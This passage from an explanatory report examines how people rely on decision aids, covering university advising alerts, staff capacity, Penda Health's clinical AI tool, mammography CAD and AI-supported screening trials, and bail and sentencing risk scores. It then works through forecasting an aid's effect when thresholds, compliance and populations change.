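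Five of the 20 kinds of intervention passed this test. They made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded interventions (67%), so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that advisers plausibly used their own knowledge to target about two in three interventions. This estimate counts every intervention of a kind that passed, without judging them individually. Advisers' notes give it some support. For example, one adviser chose classes close together for a student whose health condition made walking difficult.

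The estimate is probably generous. Students who ask for help with next term's schedule are likely to return anyway, so schedule advice would predict continued enrolment even if it had no effect. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge this problem and prove that such records alone cannot establish expertise. The test also compared students using only information from when they enrolled, such as school grades. Software that tracked their later grades could have captured some of the information that the test counted as adviser expertise. Of the 166 reasons advisers gave for asking students to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, such as a missed appointment, which software could record.

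Schechtman and colleagues did not have the risk scores that advisers saw, so they could not calculate the aid's false-positive rate, or how often advisers acted on a correct alert or ignored a wrong one. Advisers in Georgia State's comparison group also used data to decide which students to contact, so the trial did not compare alerts with no alerts. MAAPS is some evidence that intensive advising combined with alerts can help students at a well-prepared university. It cannot show how much the alerts contributed, or whether advisers would have relied on them differently if there had been more false alarms.

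### When alerts outgrow staff time

Even advisers who trust every alert can answer only so many. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, model programmes in which staff help people who have lapsed, such as tuberculosis patients who have stopped taking their medicine. People lapse at rate λ and recover without help at rate τ. Each member of staff makes μ contacts per unit of time, and a share *p* of those contacts succeed. For large programmes, staff can keep up as long as the number of staff per person is at least

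λ / (λ + τ + μ*p*).

While the number of staff per person stays above this ratio, adding people does not reduce the average benefit. Below it, people have to wait for help, and the average benefit falls in proportion to the number of staff per person.

In one example, λ is 0.4, τ is 0.35, μ is 3 and *p* is 0.1. The critical ratio is 0.4/1.05, or 0.38, so five staff can keep up with about 13 people. With five staff, the programme raises the share of time people spend on track by 14 percentage points if it serves 10 people, but by only 7 points if it serves 25. The total benefit still grows slightly, from 1.4 extra people on track at any time (10 × 0.14) to 1.75 (25 × 0.07). For 140 people, the large-programme formula gives an effect of about 1.4 points each.

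These values are illustrative, not estimates from a trial, but they show that enlarging a trial can make it less likely to detect a benefit. This happened when Boutilier and colleagues increased each group from 10 people to 35 without adding staff. They recommend that every such trial report how quickly staff responded, because too few staff can make an effective programme appear not to work.

The same thing can happen with alerts. Suppose each adviser at a university has 15 hours a week for alerts, and each alert takes half an hour. The university tests an aid with 150 students per adviser, then expands it with 300 per adviser. It also considers lowering the alert threshold.

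| Per week | Trial | Expansion | Expansion with lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 450 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Advisers | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Alerts | 72 | 288 | 540 |
| Correct-alert share | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Alerts advisers have time for | 90 | 180 | 180 |
| Share of alerts answered | 100% | 63% | 33% |
| Correct alerts answered | 36 | 90 | 60 |
| Correct alerts answered per 1,000 students | 80 | 50 | 33 |

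The advisers trust the alerts equally in all three columns and answer them in no particular order. Doubling the caseload cuts the number of correct alerts answered per 1,000 students by more than a third. Lowering the threshold reduces that number further, because false alarms take up time that advisers would have spent on students in difficulty. If advisers instead started with the highest scores each week, the lower threshold would do no harm, because they would run out of time before reaching the added alerts.

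### Telling overload from distrust

Advisers who answer 33% of alerts instead of 100% may have limited capacity or may have lost trust in the aid, though a manager might blame alert fatigue. Raji and Liu's model includes both causes, which need different remedies. Overloaded advisers need more colleagues, a ranked list of alerts or a quicker way to deal with each one. Advisers who distrust the aid need it to make fewer errors, or at least need some evidence with each alert and later news of whether it was right. Hiring more advisers would not restore their trust. Raising the alert threshold can help with either problem, but it causes more misses.

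The timing of responses can help show whether advisers leave alerts unanswered because they are overloaded or because they distrust the alerts. Overloaded advisers should answer a larger share in quiet weeks and a smaller share as soon as caseloads rise. Distrustful advisers would leave alerts unanswered even when they had time, and would answer fewer as they came across errors. Whether advisers opened an alert is a weaker clue, because they may leave it unopened for either reason.

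A university could find out more directly by giving some randomly chosen offices extra staff hours for a term. If those offices answer many more alerts than the others, lack of time was a large part of the problem. Both causes may be present, since an adviser with two minutes per alert cannot check each one properly and may start to treat them all as noise.

### Supporting clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, found that good advice was not enough to change what clinicians did. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which uses a language model to check clinicians' notes for possible mistakes. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. They did so in only about 60% of visits, and often did not follow correct advice.

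The second version checks the notes automatically. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician may open, and red for a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. While testing it, Penda found that clinicians might start to ignore alerts if the threshold was too low. Red alerts were appearing too often for gaps in patients' histories, so Penda made the threshold for those alerts more lenient.

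Penda then gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits across 15 clinics, and independent doctors rated the visit notes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

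The tool's effect grew after an initial period, once Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it. OpenAI, which supplied the model and whose staff helped write the study, calls Penda's work explaining why and how to use the tool "crucial for uptake". This is plausible, but Penda was also still revising the tool during the initial period, and clinicians were gaining practice. Clinicians were not randomly assigned to receive more or less support, so the effects of these changes can't be separated.

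The share of visits in which the tool initially raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid the problems that triggered red alerts. Some of the drop may have come from clinicians recording vital signs more often, since missing ones trigger a red alert. Either way, a network that forecast its workload from the end-of-study rate would probably underestimate it, because clinicians new to the tool might start with red alerts in 45% of visits.

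A later randomised trial covered nearly 10,000 visits at 16 Penda clinics. According to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), six Kenyan family doctors judged that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans. Treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, were 23% less common with the tool, but too few occurred to rule out chance. One of the researchers, who is working to bring the tool to other health systems, estimated that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

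Those systems may be less prepared than Penda, which has used electronic records since 2017 and introduced an earlier, rule-based decision aid in 2019. Like Georgia State, Penda had spent years building the systems and habits that its programme depended on before it tested the programme.

### Choosing the sites for a trial

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving programme run by US utilities. Predictions from the first 10 sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101, partly because utilities in more environmentally minded areas had joined early. If the most enthusiastic hospitals are the first to test an aid, their results may similarly overstate its benefits elsewhere, even if every trial is perfectly randomised.

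Published trials can also look better than routine programmes because unsuccessful trials are less likely to be published. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials of "nudges" published in academic journals with all the trials run by two large US government teams. Nudges are small changes meant to influence behaviour. They raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials but only 1.4 points in the government trials. Selective publication accounted for about 70% of the gap, so most of it did not come from programmes weakening as they grew.

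A programme may also help some people at the expense of others. Crépon and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied job-search help for young people in France. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets to offer the help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible jobseekers, then randomly chose who would get it. Those who got help found stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of those who did not.

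Alerts could have this effect if advisers respond by spending less time with other students. A trial within one office would then overstate the benefit, because the comparison group would do worse than if the aid did not exist. A university system could detect this using the same design, with advising offices in place of labour markets and staffing held constant. If students without alerts do worse in offices where more classmates have them, the alerts are diverting advisers' time.

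An organisation that plans to expand an aid to 50 sites should ideally choose its trial sites at random from those 50 instead of asking for volunteers. It should also staff them at the level it can afford after the expansion. If it can afford only one adviser per 300 students, a trial with one per 150 will not show what the expanded programme would achieve. Before each new site starts, managers can run the aid for a few weeks without showing staff its alerts, count the alerts, and compare the time needed to answer them with the hours staff have available.

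## Comparing trial results with general use: breast screening and bail

Doctors and judges have used decision aids in breast screening and bail hearings long enough that early tests can be compared with later practice. In both fields, older aids helped less in routine use than their supporters had expected. Changes in how much people relied on the aids may explain part of the shortfall, but there are several other possible explanations.

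### How older software marked mammograms

In breast screening, radiologists examine X-rays of healthy women's breasts (mammograms) and decide which women to recall for further tests. US regulators approved an early decision aid for this work, computer-aided detection (CAD), in 1998. It searched each image for masses and tiny calcium deposits and marked anything suspicious. Radiologists were meant to read the images without CAD first, then check the marked spots.

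Early tests used sets of mammograms in which cancer was much more common than in ordinary screening. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003) gave 19 radiologists 120 mammograms originally reported as negative. Thirty-one of the women had developed cancer within two years. The radiologists identified cancer in 32% of their readings of those 31 cases without CAD and 42% with it. With CAD, they also recalled more women without cancer, and the software marked 82% of the cancer-free cases. About a quarter of the women in this test had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening.

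Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) tested a later version of the software on mammograms taken at two British centres in 1996, in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*. They set it to produce about 2.5 false marks per woman. It put at least one mark on 64% of normal cases and marked 94% of the cancers originally found in 1996. At those rates, if 8 in 1,000 women have cancer, about one in 85 women with marked mammograms has cancer.

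The eight readers in this study had trained for two months. The share of cancers in their practice sets was gradually cut from 25% to 5%, so that they would get used to dismissing marks. The readers recommended recall for 7% of normal cases with a mark and 2% of those without. This gap does not show how often a mark changed a decision, because the software tends to mark the same areas that radiologists find suspicious.

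The study also gives a rough limit on what greater compliance could have achieved. It included 315 women who had cancer in 1996 or developed it later, and readers with CAD did not recommend recall for 189 of them. The software had correctly marked only 22 of those 189 cancers. If readers had acted on every correct mark, they would have caught 12% of the cancers they passed over. Many of the others were probably invisible in 1996.

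### CADET II compared one reader with two

In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram. The CADET II trial tested whether one reader using computer-aided detection (CAD) could do as well as two. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that researchers at three English centres randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. Nearly all the women therefore had their mammograms read both ways, so the two methods could be compared directly on the same images.

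| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, of 227 | 199 | 198 |
| Women recalled | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

One reader with CAD found almost exactly as many cancers as two readers, but recalled about five more women per 1,000. This was a good result for a screening service short of readers. However, the trial had no group with one reader and no CAD, so it could not show how much the software contributed.

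Most American clinics had one radiologist reading each mammogram, and they added CAD to assist that radiologist instead of using it to replace a second one. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, commented at the time that the differences between British and American practice made the trial's implications for the United States unclear. A disappointing American result would therefore not necessarily contradict CADET II, even if radiologists in both countries relied equally on CAD's marks.

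### What happened in American clinics

In 2001, American radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the government insurer for older people, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The extra payment gave clinics a reason to buy the software whether or not it improved their readings, so its rapid spread is weak evidence that radiologists found it useful.

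The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium links mammography records to cancer registries in several US states. Researchers used its data to compare readings with and without CAD in three overlapping periods:

| | Film, 1998–2002 | Film, 1998–2006 | Digital, 2003–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Before and after CAD at 7 facilities | Before and after CAD at 25 facilities | With and without CAD across 66 facilities |
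| Recall rate without CAD | 10.1% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Recall rate with CAD | 13.2% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Sensitivity without CAD | 80.4% | – | 87.3% |
| Sensitivity with CAD | 84.0% | No change | 85.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms, without / with CAD | 4.15 / 4.20 | No increase | 4.1 / 4.1 |

At the first seven facilities, biopsies rose by 20% after CAD arrived, but radiologists found almost no additional cancers. Sensitivity rose, but this could be due to chance, since only 156 mammograms read with CAD were from women with cancer. A larger share of the detected cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that often grows slowly. This fits the software's tendency to mark calcium deposits.

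Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, extended the analysis to 1.6 million film mammograms. CAD was still associated with more false positives and did not improve the detection of invasive cancer, but the change was much smaller. NEJM Clinician reports that recall rates rose by only half a percentage point at facilities that adopted CAD. The digital comparison showed no increase.

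One possible explanation is that radiologists learned to dismiss false marks, which would be a mostly helpful change in reliance. But the software was also updated during these years, digital images replaced film, and the later analyses covered different facilities. At the first seven facilities, the effect of CAD did not change detectably over an average of 18 months' use, which is some evidence against rapid learning.

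The choice of facilities may also have exaggerated the early rise in recalls. Before adopting CAD, the seven facilities recalled fewer women than the 36 that never adopted it (10.1% compared with 11.2%). If their rate had been unusually low by chance, it would have risen somewhat even without CAD. But it rose well above the other facilities' rate, so a return to the average is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

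None of the three analyses recorded how many false marks each radiologist had seen. Most research on decision aids in routine use also fails to measure people's exposure to false alarms, and it is usually observational. Such research can show that an aid performed worse than expected, but it provides weaker evidence of the cause.

### Did radiologists rely on the absence of a mark?

The most worrying American result comes from 107 radiologists who read some digital mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. One would expect this if they relied too much on the absence of a mark and examined unmarked areas less carefully.

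This result is fragile, however. The typical radiologist in this group used CAD for 93% of mammograms, so the remaining 7% may have come from unusual clinics or patients. The adjusted odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.29 to 0.97, so the data are also compatible with almost no difference. The researchers advised caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

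Other American figures were more favourable. Yee (2008), in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, reports a sensitivity of 90.4% for single reading with CAD, compared with 81.4% for the first reader in double reading. But readers found nearly the same number of cancers per 1,000 women in both groups, 4.20 with CAD and 4.12 without. Dividing these rates by sensitivity gives about 4.6 known cancers per 1,000 women in the CAD group and 5.1 in the other. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from fewer recorded misses. CAD may have prevented some misses, but the women in that group may also have had fewer cancers to miss.

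Laboratory experiments can test more directly whether people rely on the absence of a CAD mark. Melina Kunar's research group at the University of Warwick has repeatedly found that people without medical training miss more cancers when CAD fails to mark them. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested whether this also happens when the software displays a message beside the image instead of marking a spot on it.

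In four experiments, 152 participants each looked at 300 mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer that the researchers had added. The simulated software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images, so its correct-alert share was 18%. The researchers varied the wording of the alert and what appeared on the other images:

| Experiment | Message on flagged images | Message on other images |
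|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Participants generally missed more cancers when the software had not flagged them. The difference was larger when every image carried a message, so an explicit all-clear seems to have encouraged more misplaced trust than a blank screen. Participants missed the fewest cancers overall in Experiment 1. The wording had no detectable effect on the overall number of false alarms.

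Kunar's group had earlier tried warning people about CAD's errors. A mild warning made no detectable difference. A stronger one told participants that the marks were often wrong and to ignore them. On wrongly marked images, this reduced both misses and false alarms when half of the images in the test contained a cancer, but only false alarms when 10% did. A warning that works in training on a test set enriched with cancers may therefore do less to prevent missed cancers in a screening clinic, where fewer than 1% of cases are cancers.

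These experiments support the idea that radiologists could come to rely too much on the absence of a mark, but they cannot show how much such reliance contributed to the results in American clinics. The participants were mostly students who saw one image at a time, whereas radiologists have years of training and can compare several views with a woman's earlier mammograms. Patterson and Kunar also had no group working without the software, so their experiments compare forms of message and do not measure the net effect of having an aid.

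### Using AI to sort mammograms

CAD of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. Newer systems learn from large collections of images. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) distinguishes between using them to sort screening examinations by cancer risk and using them to highlight suspicious findings within an image.

A mark that software places on a mammogram helps only if the radiologist responds to it. Software that sorts cases by risk instead changes who reads each mammogram, for example by sending high-risk cases to two radiologists and the rest to one. The second radiologist will look at a high-risk case even if the first doesn't trust the software. Reliance still matters, because a radiologist who knows that a case has a low score may examine it less carefully.

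Sorting also changes the base rate of cancer that radiologists face in each group. Suppose 6 in 1,000 women have a cancer that is visible on a mammogram, and the software gives its top score to a tenth of all women, including 87% of those with cancer. About 5% of the women in the top group then have cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the others.

The main evidence for this approach comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial, the software also marked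 suspicious findings for the radiologists. The trial therefore tested sorting and marking together and cannot separate their effects.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final analysis, with colleagues. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next screening is due. The trial's results include:

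| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026). *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI support and 2.0% without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

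The trial was designed to test whether AI support led to many more interval cancers, and found that it did not. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that 105,934 women were randomised, so the two rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers, and the 12% reduction could easily be due to chance.

Radiologists with AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still have helped. The European Cancer Prevention Organization notes in its position paper that most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. Results from the next round of screening would help show how many of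 these cancers radiologists would have found then anyway.

MASAI is much stronger evidence of benefit than the early tests of CAD, because it randomised women in an ordinary screening programme with a realistic base rate. But it leaves open how radiologists' behaviour might change after years of use. It randomised women rather than radiologists, just as the Dane County bail trial randomised cases rather than judges, so it was not designed to measure how exposure to the software affects radiologists.

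The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of its AI system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers detected at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. Updating the software would therefore send a second reader more of the cancers that radiologists already find, but not noticeably more of those they miss.

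### AI in routine screening in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports the German PRAIM study, which covered 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. The researchers counted an examination in the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists used it.

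Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, an increase of about 18%. They recalled 3.7% of women in the AI group and 3.8% in the other. Because radiologists chose when to use the software, the two groups could differ in other ways. The researchers adjusted for who had read the images and for the software's own assessment of them, but they could not rule out every difference. The results did not include interval cancers, so they cannot show how many cancers radiologists missed in each group.

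The software labelled some examinations as normal, which let radiologists spend less time on them. It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared only when a radiologist had judged an examination normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious. The share of these alerts that radiologists accepted is therefore close to a direct measure of their responsiveness. The alert appeared in nearly 4,000 examinations, about 1.5% of those in the AI group. Radiologists accepted about 27% of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

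About one alert in 19 led to the discovery of a cancer that the radiologist had been about to pass over. With the older CAD, even on optimistic assumptions, a radiologist had to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer found. It was sensible to ignore most of those marks, and the same radiologist might respond differently to the newer alerts. The low acceptance rate is harder to judge, because not all the women whose radiologists rejected the alert had further tests, so nobody knows how many of them had cancer.

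Detection rose by 29% in MASAI and 18% in PRAIM, but this difference does not show that the benefit shrank in routine use. Sweden and Germany used different software and reading rules. German radiologists in the comparison group also found more cancers, at 5.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in Sweden. Some German radiologists used the AI for only part of their work, which would have limited its effect. Together, the two studies suggest that CAD's disappointing results were not an inevitable consequence of giving radiologists a decision aid.

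### Kentucky's judges went back to old habits

Supporters of risk scores in bail decisions expected large reductions in jailing. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated what would have happened in New York City if an algorithm had decided which defendants to release. They estimated that the city could have jailed up to 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. The estimate assumed that the algorithm's decisions would be carried out in every case, with no judicial discretion.

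Judges in Kentucky kept that discretion under a 2011 law that required them to consider a risk score when setting bail. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the default became release without any requirement to pay, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it.

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. If judges had followed the recommendations based on the risk assessment, about 90% of defendants would have been released without a money requirement at the first bail decision, but only about 29% were. The law requiring judges to consider the assessment changed how they set bail, but it increased the share of defendants released before trial only slightly. Missed court dates and new crimes also rose slightly. The changes faded over the following years as judges returned to their earlier habits.

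This fading is clearer evidence that reliance changed than anything in the American CAD studies, since judges moved away from a recommendation that the law still required them to consider. But false alarms may not have been the cause. Detention hides wrong high scores, so the errors judges hear about mostly involve defendants rated low-risk who miss court or commit a new crime. A few memorable cases like these could have made judges more cautious, but so could a loss of political attention to the reform. The court records cannot establish the cause because they do not show which errors each judge knew about.

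Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, examined which judges departed from Kentucky's recommendations and for which defendants. Judges in counties with a larger share of white residents changed their practice more after the law. Individual judges were also more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. A single statewide compliance rate would hide both patterns and would be a poor basis for predicting how an aid would work in a state with different judges or defendants.

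In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Albright compared Kentucky cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation along with the score. For defendants near the borderline, a lenient recommendation made a lenient bail decision about 40% more likely. Albright suggests this was because the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face if a defendant they released committed a violent crime. If so, how much judges respond to a recommendation depends partly on who will be held responsible for a mistake, and it could change after a public scandal even if the score's error rates stayed the same.

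Kentucky may also have been a favourable place to introduce risk scores. It adopted them early and was often held up as a model for other states. The scores could have even less effect in states with less experienced pretrial services.

### Virginia's judges had aims that the score left out

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Its legislature wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of these offenders out of prison. The state tried the score in a few courts from 1997 and extended it to all courts in 2002. Judges saw the recommendation but could ignore it.

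Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges gave longer sentences than they otherwise would have to people with high risk scores, and shorter ones to people with low scores. But the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason was that judges often gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores implied. Youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raised a defendant's score, but judges have long regarded it as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. Their leniency removed much of the benefit the state had hoped to gain from better predictions.

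An observer who counted only reoffending would record these departures as mistakes. In many of them, the judge probably accepted that a young defendant was likely to reoffend but did not think this justified a longer sentence. Reducing the score's false-positive rate would not have persuaded these judges to follow it, because they may well have believed the high scores they departed from.

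## Predicting the effect under new error rates and checking it after rollout

A realistic forecast of an aid's effect includes how often people act on its output, and works out what would happen if that changed.

### Added detections and needless actions

Take the ward where 100 of every 1,000 patients have a condition, and suppose that doctors working alone find 60 of them. The aid adds a detection only when the doctors would have missed the patient, the aid raises an alert and the doctor acts on it. So

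added detections = positives missed unaided × sensitivity × compliance

false alerts acted on = negatives × false-positive rate × compliance.

The hospital's trial measured 75% compliance, and managers are now considering a lower threshold:

| Per 1,000 patients | Trial threshold | Lower threshold, compliance holds | Lower threshold, compliance falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives that doctors miss unaided | 40 | 40 | 40 |
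| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Compliance | 75% | 75% | 40% |
| Added detections | 24 | 27 | 14 |
| False alerts | 45 | 180 | 180 |
| False alerts acted on | 34 | 135 | 72 |

Compliance could plausibly fall to 40%. The share of alerts that are correct drops from 64% to 33%, and a proportional drop in compliance would bring it to about 39%.

The lower threshold matches the trial's 24 added detections when 36 × compliance = 24, so the break-even compliance is 67%. In general, break-even compliance is the old compliance times the old sensitivity, divided by the new sensitivity.

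This break-even ignores the needless actions. Even if compliance holds, the lower threshold adds 101 needless actions for three more detections, or about 34 per detection. If a missed case does less than 34 times as much harm as a needless action, the lower threshold is worse even at the trial's compliance rate. If a missed case does 50 times as much harm, the lower threshold breaks even at 72% compliance. It would then improve the net benefit by about 4% if compliance held and cut it by about 44% if compliance fell to 40%. Because the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain, managers would want good evidence about compliance before they moved the threshold.

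The compliance figure for true alerts has to measure responsiveness, which is the share of patients treated because of the alert among those whom doctors would otherwise have missed. In the trial, the aid flagged 80 patients with the condition. Doctors would have found 48 of them anyway and found 24 of the other 32 because of the alert, so responsiveness was 75%. They acted on 72 of the 80 true alerts, or 90%, but using that figure in the formula would forecast 29 added detections instead of 24. If the aid runs silently in the control group, researchers can see that doctors there treat 60% of the patients with the condition whom it flags, and calculate responsiveness as (90% − 60%) / (100% − 60%) = 75%.

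### When the aid misses the same patients as the doctors

The forecast assumes that the aid's misses are independent of the doctors', so it flags 80% of the patients they miss and 80% of those they find. But a patient with unusual symptoms may be hard for both to detect. Suppose the aid still flags 80 of the 100 patients at the trial threshold, but these are 57 of the 60 that doctors find without it and 23 of the 40 they miss. At the lower threshold, it flags 59 of the 60 and 31 of the 40.

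| | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at trial threshold, of 40 missed unaided | 32 | 23 |
| Flagged at lower threshold, of 40 missed unaided | 36 | 31 |
| Added detections at trial threshold | 24 | 17 |
| Added detections at lower threshold, 75% compliance | 27 | 23 |
| Added detections at lower threshold, 40% compliance | 14 | 12 |
| Break-even compliance | 67% | 56% |

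Overlap makes the aid less useful at either threshold, but it strengthens the case for the lower one, because the doctors would have missed most of the newly flagged patients. With 80% sensitivity and 75% compliance, the trial-threshold figure could be from 15 to 30, depending on how many of the doctors' missed cases the aid catches.

The degree of overlap varies between tasks. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people online to judge whether statements were true, with and without an AI's assessment. Among statements with the same correct answer, the correlation between people's unaided assessments and the AI's was only 0.13 to 0.20. By contrast, if lending software uses all the information a loan officer has, the officer may have nothing to add. People may also fail to notice the overlap, a mistake that Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026)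 call correlation neglect and model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. For example, a doctor making this mistake would treat the aid's agreement as a second opinion when both opinions rest on the same blood test.

Researchers can measure the overlap directly if they record the aid's recommendations for the control group without showing them to clinicians, and later establish which patients had the condition. They then count the control-group patients with the condition whom clinicians missed but the aid flagged.

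The forecast also assumes that without the aid, doctors would have treated none of the patients who trigger false alerts. Healthy patients who trigger an alert often look ill to doctors too. If doctors would have treated 20% of them anyway, the aid causes 27 needless actions at the trial threshold rather than 34.

Finally, the net gain of 24 detections depends on doctors still finding the 60 patients they would find alone. At the trial threshold, the aid misses 12 of them if its errors are independent of the doctors'. If doctors overlooked a quarter of those 12 because the aid had not flagged them, the net gain would fall to 21.

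### What reweighting can correct

Researchers often reweight a trial's results to forecast the effect for a different set of patients. Suppose the aid raised the share of correct decisions by 12 percentage points for patients under 65 and by 4 points for older ones. If half of the trial's patients were under 65, the average effect was 8 points. At a hospital where a quarter of patients are under 65, the forecast is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 points.

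Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an effect transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new population from a trial in the old one and observational data from the new one. In their example, a trial in Los Angeles estimates a treatment's effect at each age, and New York's population is older. Weighting these estimates by New York's age distribution gives the correct effect for New York only if the treatment has the same average effect at each age in both cities.

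That assumption is riskier when the recorded variable is only a proxy for the one that matters. Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and skill has no influence on the outcome. If New Yorkers differ in skill only because they learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. But the result needs adjusting if they differ in skill because they are older. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so researchers have to know why the cities differ. A hospital that reweights by ward faces the same problem, because patients in one intensive care unit may be much sicker than those in another.

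Pearl and Bareinboim make these assumptions visible with a "selection diagram". Researchers draw arrows from causes to effects, then mark every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. They assume that every unmarked variable has the same mechanism in both.

For a decision aid, the arrows run from the patient's condition to the alert, the doctor's decision and the outcome. If only the patients differ from those in the trial, reweighting can work. If managers lower the threshold, the alert needs a mark too, but researchers can still combine the doctors' measured response to an alert with the new number of alerts. In the ward example, that calculation gives 27 added detections. But if the extra false alarms change how doctors respond to an alert, the decision needs a mark as well. A trial with one threshold contains no data on that new response, so reweighting cannot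 show whether the aid would add 27 detections or 14. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method requires knowing which mechanisms stay the same.

Data from a hospital that already uses the lower threshold would help, but its doctors may differ from the trial's in other ways.

### Support factors and the case for measuring them

Deaton and Cartwright (2018) argue that we need a reason to expect a trial's average effect to carry over. A cause usually has its effect only when other conditions are present, which they call support factors. Leaving a television on can burn a house down, but only with something like faulty wiring and flammable material. A cause has the same average effect in two populations only if the support factors have the same net effect, on average, in both. Paying parents to send their children to school has succeeded in many trials, yet the 29 estimates they cite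 of its effect on attendance range from −8 to +38 percentage points.

A new hospital may lack some of an aid's support factors, which include staff time, other evidence for checking alerts, and doctors' willingness to act on them. Deaton and Cartwright accept that reweighting can adjust for such differences, but only if researchers have measured all the factors that alter the effect and the same causal structure holds in both places. They make a similar objection to Pearl and Bareinboim's more general method. A randomised trial is attractive because it can estimate an effect without a full account of the causes, but researchers need that account to apply the result elsewhere.

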